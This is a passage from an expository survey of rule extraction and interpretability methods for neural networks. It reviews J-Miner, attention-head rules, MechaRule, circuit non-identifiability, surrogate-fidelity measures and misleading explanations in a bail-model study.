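The list stays manageable because activations and weights of limited size can encode only a limited number of such paths. If the inputs are uniformly random, the running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, the guarantee includes a factor that grows like 2ʳ for a tree of depth *r*, where 2ʳ is 32 at depth 5 and more than a billion at depth 30.

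The paper tests the algorithm on networks trained to reproduce random trees over 100 yes-or-no inputs. For trees of depth five, the algorithm examined about 539,000 candidate paths, 0.02% of those possible, and recovered trees that were correct on 97% to 100% of inputs. When it kept only the ten best candidates at each level, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

These networks had learned trees because their training data came from trees. A language model that classifies tweets isn't a small tree over words, and no theorem guarantees that a short rule over its activations exists, so we have to test whether one does.

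### Reading words from hidden states

Gao and colleagues tested their method, J-Miner, on text classifiers. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for six two-class tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, sentiment in film reviews, sarcasm in headlines, formality, and toxicity. Each classifier receives instructions, then the text, then the word "Decision:", and produces a label.

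A hidden state is a list of unlabeled numbers. The last step of a language model, however, turns the final hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The *Jacobian lens*, a technique from earlier in 2026, makes this step usable on hidden states from earlier layers. For a hidden state **h** at layer ℓ, the scores are

**r** = U · Norm(Jℓ **h**).

The matrix Jℓ describes how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden states at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Norm is the model's rescaling step, and U turns the result into vocabulary scores. Since Jℓ is an average over unrelated text, it may be a poor approximation for any particular tweet.

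J-Miner then builds its rules as follows:

1. At every position in the text, and in each layer from 14 to 23 (the last), keep the three highest-scoring vocabulary entries.
2. Remove words that appear in the instructions or name the task's labels, such as "toxic" or "spam".
3. Call the signal *hate* "on" if "hate" was among the top three at any position in any of these layers.
4. Among signals that are on in at least 3% of texts, rank each by the gap between how often it is on when the classifier gives one label and how often when it gives the other. Keep the top *K*.
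5. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers from these *K* signals.

Suppose *bad* is on in 70% of the texts that the classifier calls negative and 20% of those it calls positive. The gap is 0.5. The rule "if *bad* is on, answer negative" matches the classifier on 70% of the first group and 80% of the second, which averages 75%. In general, the best rule over one signal scores ½ + gap/2 on this average. (The gap is also *NEUROLOGIC*'s purity minus 1, if both use the same labels.)

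Ranking signals separately ignores overlap between them. For example, *bad* and *worse* may carry much the same information. Even so, with two signals the ranking gives an average fidelity of 81.1%, only slightly below the 82.1% from an exhaustive search for the best pair.

The rule in step 5 takes one of two forms. A Boolean rule combines up to five signals with AND, OR and NOT. A *scorecard* adds up weights,

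*z* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ,

where each *c* is 1 if its signal is on and 0 if it is off, and answers "positive" when *z* is above zero. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the signal *amazing* comes on at "soooo" and raises the score. *Bad* and *worse* lower it by more, and the total is −2.255, so the scorecard answers "negative", as the classifier does. The Boolean rule gives the same answer because it requires both *bad* and *worse* to be off in a positive text.

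### Sixteen signals against sixteen words

Gao and colleagues compared the scorecards with rules over the same number of words, chosen and weighted in the same way. The table gives fidelity on held-out texts.

| Task | Most common answer | 16 words | 1 signal | Boolean rule, up to 5 signals | 16 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment, tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
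| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Sentiment, film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

In repeat comparisons on four of these tasks, with larger Qwen models and with Gemma, Llama and Phi models, the signals beat the words every time. The signals also beat the words on three further tasks with more than two labels, though barely on HateXplain, a hate-speech task, where 16 signals reached 66.0% and 16 words reached 65.3%.

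This comparison gives the signal rules an advantage, though. The word rules could use only words that occur in at least 3% of the texts, and just 24 words qualified for sarcasm. A student with thousands of words would do better, but nobody could read it. More importantly, most of a language model's computation goes into producing a signal. A rule over *hate* can be short because the teacher has already done the hard work of detecting hatefulness in a comment that never mentions it. The scorecard describes how the signals combine but doesn't explain how the teacher computes them.

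If these signals already contained the teacher's final answer, copying the teacher would be easy and uninformative. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that they don't. On both sentiment tasks and on toxicity, signals from layer 14 alone came within two points of the full set. At that layer, a label read from the position after "Decision:" agreed with the classifier's final answer on only 55% to 60% of texts, so the answer had not yet formed there.

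The instructions name the task before the text begins, so the teacher's hidden states at the text's own words could already hold a running judgment. When Gao and colleagues ignored positions that contain only sentence-ending punctuation, fidelity on toxicity fell from 90.5% to 85.3%. A full stop isn't itself toxic, so any information about toxicity at those positions must come from earlier words.

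### What the names stand for

On average, the word that names a signal occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the signal is on. For toxicity, the figure is 1.5%. These exact matches are also less useful than the other cases, since scorecards refitted without them reach 88.6% and scorecards that use only exact matches reach 63.3%. Anyone who takes *hate* in a rule to mean "the comment contains the word hate" will therefore misread nearly every case. "Not *bad*" is just as easy to misread, since it means only that "bad" was never in the top three.

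Fidelity doesn't measure whether the names are apt. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues left out the matrix Jℓ and read the vocabulary scores directly. Average fidelity rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.8%, but only 24 of the 64 selected names were complete English words, down from 63. The others were foreign-script tokens and fragments such as "pekt" and "erci". They also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Its features have no names, yet they gave the highest fidelity, 91.7%.

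Gao and colleagues separately tested whether the words behind a signal matter to the teacher. For each text, they took the active signal with the largest weight, deleted the words where it was active, and checked whether the teacher's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. In one toxic comment, *hate* was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the teacher's margin from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed its answer, while deleting "won" and "best" changed nothing.

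Across the six tasks, the deletions moved the score as predicted about 61% of the time, compared with 48% for deleting the same number of random words. The difference is clear on every task, but in the remaining cases the score moved the wrong way or not at all. The test also covered only 63% of the texts, because the others had no active signal or no suitable words to delete. Deleting words also changes many things at once. In the example, three other signals turned off along with *hate*. The result therefore shows that J-Miner finds words that matter, but not that the teacher uses the signal.

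### Errors the rules repeat

The 16-signal scorecards have an error-following rate of 66.2%, compared with 50.9% for the word rules, which is about chance. The published figures imply that the scorecards match the teachers on about 90% of the texts that the teachers get right. The scorecards are therefore considerably less reliable on the teachers' errors, where an auditor most needs them.

Refitting the weights of the same signals to the true labels lowers this rate only to 63.7%. Learning from the teachers' answers instead of the truth reproduced only seven more of the teachers' 281 errors. On this evidence, the weights could just as well describe how any model should combine these signals to do the task as how the teachers combine them.

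However, the comparison is less decisive than it looks, because on five of the six tasks, 1,800 of the 2,400 texts used for fitting were the classifier's own training examples. The classifier presumably gives nearly all of those their true labels, so the two fits had almost the same targets and were bound to produce similar weights. Fitting both versions on new labeled texts, where the classifier makes more mistakes, would be a fairer test.

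If the weights don't produce the repeated errors, the signals probably do. When the *hate* signal comes on for a harmless comment, a scorecard with any sensible weights will label the comment toxic. An auditor would want to know that the mistake lies in how the teacher represents the comment and not in how it weighs the evidence. But some texts are ambiguous or mislabeled, and any classifier would get them "wrong". Gao and colleagues already have classifiers from other model families for four of the tasks, so they could check how often a scorecard built on Gemma's signals repeats Qwen's errors. If it does so nearly as often as Qwen's own scorecard, we learn little about Qwen from the errors, because they come mostly from the texts.

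### A better copy from worse signals

A scorecard over internal signals can't run without the teacher, so Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the *text reader*, to predict the 16 signals directly from the text. They kept the scorecard's weights unchanged. In a second version, they also trained the reader to match the teacher's final verdict, but at test time they still computed each answer by applying the scorecard to the predicted signals.

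| Where the 16 signals come from | Fidelity | Accuracy of the signals (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's hidden states | 88.8% | – |
| Reader trained on the signals only | 91.1% | .686 |
| Reader trained on the signals and the verdict | 93.3% | .655 |
| Same small network, no signals or scorecard | 92.8% | – |

The second reader gets more signals wrong than the first, but its answers are closer to the teacher's. Both readers also match the teacher's answers better than the teacher's real signals do. On average, the second reader gets about four of the 16 signals wrong per text, and it gets all 16 right on only 17% of texts.

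The errors help because they tend to push the score towards the teacher's verdict. The second reader's errors do this in 91% of the cases where they change the score. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first reader missed *amazing*, which was on, and switched on seven negative signals that were off. This moved the score from −2.255 to −8.782, which left the answer unchanged but made it more emphatic. On other texts, errors like these bring the scorecard's answer into agreement with the teacher's. The second reader corrected 8.3% of all answers and made 3.9% wrong, which accounts for the gain of 4.4 points.

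In effect, the reader works out the verdict and then sets the signals to match. This is clearest for sarcasm, where the second reader had its worst signals, with a macro-F1 of .363, but its largest gain, from 75.0% to 89.3%. An auditor who used this version would see a short, readable list of reasons for each decision, but many of those reasons would never have been present in the teacher. Gao and colleagues likewise treat only the version that runs on the teacher's own activations as a description of the teacher's decision logic.

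### Rules for what an attention head does

J-Miner explains a classifier's answer in terms of its signals. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that explain the signals themselves. Their teacher is a single *attention head*, a transformer unit that carries information between positions, and they test on GPT-2 small.

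Let **x**ᵢ be the vector at position *i*. At position *t*, the head outputs

**y**ₜ = Σ *a*ₜᵢ W_V **x**ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all positions up to *t*. The attention weights *a*ₜᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each is proportional to exp(W_Q **x**ₜ · W_K **x**ᵢ), and W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices. A sparse autoencoder then breaks each input vector into features, such as one that is active on the word "If", and another does the same for the head's output.

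This gives two scores for explaining an output feature **u**. Let **d** be the vector of an input feature. The *value score* of feature *k*, W_V **d**ₖ · **u**, is how much *k* raises or lowers **u** when the head attends to it. The *attention score*, W_Q **d**_q · W_K **d**ₖ, is how strongly a position with feature *q* attends to an earlier position with feature *k*. Friedman and colleagues read three types of rule from these scores:

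- A *skip-gram rule*: if *k* occurs and *q* comes later, **u** becomes active. One feature in the first layer responds to "If … then".
- An *absence rule*: **u** stays low if a distractor is present. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A *counting rule*: **u** depends on how often something occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times.

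Absence rules arise because the weights add up to 1. Suppose that before normalization "://" has a weight of 8 and everything else has 2 in total. If the value score of "://" is 1 and the rest contribute nothing, the output is 0.8. If "twitter" is then added with a weight of 30 and a value score of −0.1, the share of "://" drops to 8/40, and the output is 0.2 − 0.075, or 0.125. Most of the fall comes from the smaller share of "://", so a distractor can lower the output without a strongly negative value score. In the real example, the value score of "twitter" is only −0.007.

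The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at texts that activate it strongly. Someone who did only that would probably never notice that "twitter" matters, which is a good argument for reading rules from the weights.

To extract the rules, Friedman and colleagues had to choose among about 600 million pairs of input features. For each output feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 input features that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their value and attention scores or by how much each pair affected the output on sample texts. The student is a list of skip-gram rules, and it predicts that the output feature is active if any rule applies.

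Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 such rules describe most features well. The fit gets worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules. They suggest that their input features may be the wrong units for those layers. The rules are also harder to read there, because each input vector corresponds to a single word or word piece only in the first layer. In later layers, the conditions are themselves features that need explaining.

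Rules that apply too often score too well in this evaluation. The positive examples are the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the negative ones are random texts in which it is inactive. Few random texts contain a web address, so a rule that ignores "twitter" would score almost as well as one that accounts for it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The number of rules is another difficulty. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, a full description could require 29 million rules, not counting the layers between the attention layers.

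The paper is inconsistent about how common absence rules are. The figure is over a fourth of features in the first layer according to the abstract, over a third of skip-gram features according to the introduction, and the majority according to the results section. The last figure appears to cover all layers, and the share rises in higher ones. The first two may count different things. All three are probably too high, because the criterion requires only that *some* input feature attract more attention than *k* and have a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, one will often meet this criterion by chance. Still, in the first layer, adding a distracting word to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and extra copies lowered it further.

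### Tying rules to neurons by switching them off

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which switches off neurons in the network and learns rules for when this changes the answer. By contrast, J-Miner's deletion test changes the text, and the attention rules come from the weights.

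Its main benign test is arithmetic. The models see prompts such as "17 + 25 =", with numbers up to 299, and the behavior to explain is whether the answer is correct. MechaRule works in four stages:

1. Learn rules for when the model succeeds. A language model proposes conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and a rule learner combines the useful ones.
2. Use a fast gradient-based method to shortlist neurons that may matter.
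3. Switch off groups of neurons, and keep halving any group that might contain one with a large effect.
4. For each neuron found, learn a rule that predicts which prompts change their outcome when that neuron is off.

A "neuron" here is one of the numbers that a layer's feedforward part adds to the hidden state. A neuron is "off" when it is replaced by its average value while the model writes its answer.

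If one neuron among 1,536 matters, finding it by repeated halving takes about 22 runs over the prompts, with both halves tested at each step, while testing every neuron separately takes 1,536. In one layer of Qwen2-7B, switching off a group of 475 neurons left almost no correct answers. One half of the group was responsible, and further splitting led to a single neuron. Switching it off cut accuracy from 100% to 3% or less on the selected prompts. The method depends on strong neurons having a noticeable effect even when they are tested as part of a large group.

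| Model | Accuracy on arithmetic | Neurons found | Neurons with a good rule on held-out prompts | Correct answers that at least one neuron breaks | Wrong answers that at least one neuron fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

A "good" rule has a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes. For Qwen2-7B, 114 neurons have good rules on held-out prompts, but only 41 do when Sovrano and colleagues fit and score the rules on all the prompts. One would expect the opposite, so the held-out figure may depend heavily on which prompts were held out.

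The 100% figures are also less impressive than they look. An answer counts as broken if switching off *any* one of the neurons breaks it, and a few neurons break nearly every answer. GPT-J gets only 2% of the prompts right to begin with. Some of the neurons are also weak, because the search keeps any neuron whose effect *could* reach 20%, given the small sample. Switching off one of these neurons left accuracy at 98% on prompts that matched the rule and 89% on the others.

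To see what the search misses, Sovrano and colleagues switched off every shortlisted neuron separately for one rule per model. The search, which needed only 2% to 4% as many runs, had found 456 of the 596 neurons whose removal breaks correct answers, including all 89 that break at least half the answers in one of the two sets of prompts. It had found only 24 of the 207 neurons whose removal corrects wrong answers. Their effects are often too weak to show up in a large group of neurons.

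Sovrano and colleagues also applied MechaRule to HANS, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, designed to catch models that rely on shared words. They found 29 neurons in Qwen2-7B, and the rules for 23 of them performed well on held-out examples. This worked only when they switched neurons off both while the model read the sentences and while it answered. The relevant computation apparently happens during reading, so the arithmetic setup would have missed it.

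Unlike the students in earlier sections, MechaRule's rules predict when a neuron is necessary for the model's answer, rather than the answer itself. A rule such as "the result is between 175 and 200" would identify when a certain neuron is necessary, but not what it computes. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neurons are necessary under this kind of intervention, not that they are sufficient or the only ones involved. Replacing a neuron's value with an average can also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and the model may then answer incorrectly for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. When the researchers instead used the closest observed value for each neuron, the number of neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50.

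The choice of method has an even greater effect on where the important neurons seem to be. In Qwen2-7B, 37 of the top 50 arithmetic neurons on the gradient-based shortlist were in layer 27, near the output, and none were in layers 3 or 4. When Sovrano and colleagues ranked neurons by the measured effect of switching them off, 42 of the top 50 were in layers 3 and 4.

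## What matching outputs leaves unknown about the teacher's mechanism

A teacher's *mechanism* is the computation that produces its outputs. Many different computations can produce the same outputs, so high fidelity can't show that a student works the way the teacher does. Even two methods of looking inside Qwen2-7B placed its arithmetic neurons in different layers, and an investigator who has only a model's answers has even less evidence.

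### Three students with perfect scores

Suppose no account in the company's records has more than one p or more than one g, and whenever both occur, the g comes immediately after the p because every thief acted quickly. An investigator distills the security model on these records and gets three students: the counting rule "at least one p and at least one g", the ordering rule "some g comes after a p", and the three-state automaton, which requires the g to come immediately after the p. All three match the teacher on every record and will match it on held-out records that follow the same pattern.

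| History | Occurs in the records? | Counting rule | Ordering rule | Automaton | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o p g | yes | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| o p o | yes | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| p o g | no | flag | flag | clear | clear |
| g p o | no | flag | clear | clear | clear |

Of the three students, only the automaton handles order correctly. For example, a customer who changes a password, pays a phone bill and then buys a gift card has the history p o g. The teacher clears this account, but the other two students would lead a support agent to expect a flag.

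More records of the same kind can't separate the students. The usual preference for short rules makes things worse, because it favors the counting rule over an automaton with nine transitions. Querying the teacher on p o g and g p o would immediately separate them. With a real model, nobody has a list of the candidate rules, so it is much harder to know which queries to make.

### Identical answers to every query

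Some differences in mechanism can't be detected with any number of queries. For example, consider two transformers in which every position can draw on both earlier and later ones. The first checks at each g whether the previous event is a p, and the second checks at each p whether the next event is a g. Both flag the account if any position finds a match, so they agree on every string. The automaton predicts both perfectly, but neither reads the string from left to right as the automaton does.

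To tell these two networks apart, the investigator has to interfere with the computation, for example by stopping each g from receiving information from other positions. The first network would then no longer flag p g o, but the second still would.

Even interfering with a network may leave many candidate explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could list and test its possible explanations.

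They first looked for *circuits*, parts of a network that can do the task on their own. They ran each candidate with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, in a way that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 valid labelings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

In the second approach, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even this strict causal test could not determine which algorithm the network used.

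As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. XOR is an extreme case, since it has only four inputs and there are many ways to sort so few activation values into gates. When the researchers trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and nobody has shown that the problem disappears in language models.

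### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The first kind of uncertainty, about inputs the investigator didn't try, has caused measurable errors. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small transformers and checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals on new kinds of input.

Their first task used nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. The transformer had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. It did this in its second layer with attention. Each position has a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and a position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

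- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- They grouped similar queries and similar keys into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster, much as early automaton extraction did with hidden states.
- They made each position attend only to its single best match.

A transformer simplified to four dimensions gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but deviated considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. A version with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Anyone who studied only these simplified versions would have underestimated what the original could do.

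The third simplification had the opposite effect. It matched the original except on nesting deeper than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is enough for easy cases. They suggest the original also used finer distinctions, which mattered more in unfamiliar cases.

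The second task was predicting the next character in computer code. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and also tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only the characters that the original model predicted correctly. The largest gap came from a head that apparently copies names from earlier in the function. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

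These transformers were tiny, and the simplified versions kept most of the original network. A rule list shares none of the teacher's parts, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the teacher on new data. The attention rules that Friedman and colleagues later extracted from GPT-2's weights avoid some of this problem, because the weights don't depend on which texts the investigator samples.

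More recent work found a similar dependence on the data in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each circuit C with

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit disabled. A circuit that fully reproduces the model's preference scores 1.

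In one task, the model receives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, each pair from one of four tasks. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. A one-way result is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other.

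They also showed that a circuit can score well even when it combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit fitted to an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed data and the high scores would have concluded that the model had one mechanism for both tasks. A rule list could likewise suggest one mechanism when the teacher uses separate ones for new and old accounts.

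### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reasons

Comparing how two models respond to changes in the input is a stricter test than comparing their answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) developed such tests in *Surrogate Fidelity* to find out when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. Their surrogates were existing language models, not rules, and hadn't been trained to imitate the targets, but most of the measures would work for any student that produces a score.

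For a yes-or-no question *x*, let ℓ(*x*) be the logarithm of the model's probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Delete segment *i* of the text, and let Δℓ(*x*, *i*) be the resulting change in ℓ. For a student S and a teacher T,

prediction fidelity = *r*²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = *r*²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T),

where *r*² is the squared correlation, from 0 to 1. The first measure compares the two models' answers, and the second compares which parts of the text those answers depend on.

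*Mechanistic fidelity* applies the same formula to internal quantities. If deleting a segment moves the final hidden state by Δ**z**, then

Δℓ = ‖Δ**z**‖ ‖**v**‖ cos(Δ**z**, **v**),

where **v** is the direction that separates "yes" from "no" in that model. One can therefore compare how far the hidden states move, or how well the movement lines up with **v**. One can also compare how much attention each segment receives. A fourth measure, *cross-level fidelity*, checks whether the student's internals predict the teacher's responses to deletions. With attention as the internal quantity, it is *r*²(α_S, Δℓ_T), where α_S is the student's attention to each segment.

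The researchers compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The table gives the median across pairs of models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The rows about internals compare only open models, except for the last row, where the targets include closed models.

| What the two models have in common | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
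| Answers | .718 | .719 |
| Effects of deletions on the answer | .451 | .168 |
| Average attention to each segment | .904 | .801 |
| Size of the change in the hidden state | .843 | .538 |
| Direction of that change | .201 | .019 |
| One model's attention and the other's deletion effects | .002 | .002 |

The models agreed much more on answers than on what the answers depended on. Their attention patterns were very similar, but the patterns gave almost no information about which deletions mattered. Similar attention is therefore poor evidence that two models work alike, even though measuring attention requires more access than testing deletions.

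The gap between the first two rows is partly an effect of pooling. If two models both get most questions right, their scores will correlate because some questions have the answer "yes" and others "no". Chlenski and colleagues report that among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the medians were .498 for answers and .428 for deletions, and among the others they were .407 and .429. Among "yes" questions that both models got right, the median was lower for answers (.214) than for deletions (.559). Their results are therefore stronger evidence that attention is weak than that models reach the same answers for different reasons.

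Deletions can also fail to reveal a wrong rule. In the records of hurried thieves, deleting one event never leaves a p and a g apart or in the wrong order, so the counting rule, the ordering rule and the automaton all respond to every deletion exactly as the teacher does. The counting and ordering rules therefore pass the test despite being wrong. Inserting an o between the p and the g would expose both rules, while swapping the p and the g would expose only the counting rule. ReX makes swaps of this kind, and Chlenski and colleagues advise choosing the change to suit the claim.

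### Making an intervention part of the test

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) requires a surrogate rule to pass an internal test as well as three tests of its outputs. The teachers were transformers that read a table of labeled rows and label a new row without further training. Three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, had almost the same accuracy on 49 datasets. The researchers proposed two simple rules for the last step of the computation.

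The *vote* rule takes the attention *a*ᵢ that the new row pays to each labeled row *i* in one late layer, and gives class *c* the score

Σ *a*ᵢ 𝟙(*y*ᵢ = *c*),

where *y*ᵢ is the label of row *i*. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the labels are A, B and B, then A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The *prototype* rule averages the final hidden vectors of the labeled rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row's vector. Like J-Miner's rules, both use the teacher's activations.

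A rule counts as a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the components that the rule names.

The vote rule met all four for TabPFNv2 on 40 of the 49 datasets, and the prototype rule met them for TabICLv2 on 43. When the researchers forced TabPFNv2's attention in layer 9 to be equal for all rows, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. They also applied each rule to the other models:

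| Model | Its own accuracy | Vote rule | Prototype rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | .854 | .804 | .523 |
| TabICLv2 | .864 | .470 | .854 |
| Mitra | .860 | .815 | .769 |

The three models therefore need different rules even though their accuracy is nearly equal, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Using the wrong rule for TabPFNv2 or TabICLv2 loses between 33 and 40 points.

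The verdicts on the individual rules are less consistent. Biloš and colleagues say that the vote rule falls short for Mitra because it is 4.5 points less accurate than the model on average, but it is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2. If 40 datasets have gaps of three points or less, the other nine must average at least about 14 points, so the rule describes TabPFNv2 well on most datasets and badly on a few. The attention experiment also provides weaker evidence than the fourth condition requires. Removing the component that the rule names shows that TabPFNv2 needs it, but the researchers acknowledge that later layers may contribute too.

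They then used the rules to predict how the models would fail. If TabPFNv2 takes a vote among similar rows, mislabeling the rows closest to all the others should hurt it. If TabICLv2 compares distances to class averages, replacing every value with its rank in the column should hurt it, because ranks distort distances. Mislabeling lowered TabPFNv2's score by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3. Ranking lowered TabICLv2's score by 10.1 points and TabPFNv2's by 8.0. Both attacks hurt these models more than they hurt an ordinary network trained on the same altered data, so the rules pointed to real weaknesses. But because each attack hurt both models, the results don't show that their mechanisms differ.

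One could design a similar test for an automaton extracted from a recurrent network. An investigator would identify a few units that seem to record "the last event was p", take a run that has read o o, replace only those units' values with their values after o p, and then feed in g. If the network flags the account, those units probably do the job that the state *waiting* does in the automaton. Copying the whole hidden state after o p would show nothing new, because feeding in g would then only repeat the query o p g.

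The details of such an experiment can change its result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly small choices in how researchers disable the rest of the network. MechaRule's list of neurons also depended heavily on the replacement value. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use two models' internal representations to estimate whether the models share an interpretation, without first working out what that interpretation is. Their method could show whether two teachers need different explanations, but it wouldn't supply the rules.

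### Rules that hide what a model uses

An auditor often cares less about a model's exact computation than about whether it uses a particular input, such as race, and fidelity can't establish that either. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with an example in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the data. The teacher outputs yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the student outputs yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0. Their outputs always match on the data, even though they use different features. If the law forbids using *x*₂ and *x*₁ is harmless, the student makes an unacceptable teacher look acceptable.

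Features don't have to match perfectly for this to happen. Suppose the best available rules disagree with the teacher on a share *d* of cases. Let ε_R be how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the teacher, and let ε_A be the extra disagreement from keeping those features out of the rules that explain this substitute model. Lakkaraju and Bastani's argument implies that some set of rules without forbidden features disagrees with the teacher on at most

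*d* + 2ε_R + ε_A

of cases. With values of 1%, 2% and 1%, that is 6%, so the clean-looking rules would have a fidelity of at least 94%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail to test the effect on people. Law students named race and gender as the features that a bail model should most clearly avoid, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates as those they most wanted it to use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates. The model was a set of rules, so they knew exactly what it used. With a version of MUSE, they wrote three other sets of rules that imitated it. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

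| What the participant saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences were very large. The participants had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. These rules were deliberately misleading, but an ordinary rule learner could produce similar ones by accident if a harmless feature fit slightly better.

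*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the reverse mistake, in which an explanation names a feature that the model may not use. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model's poor fit could explain the effect of race.

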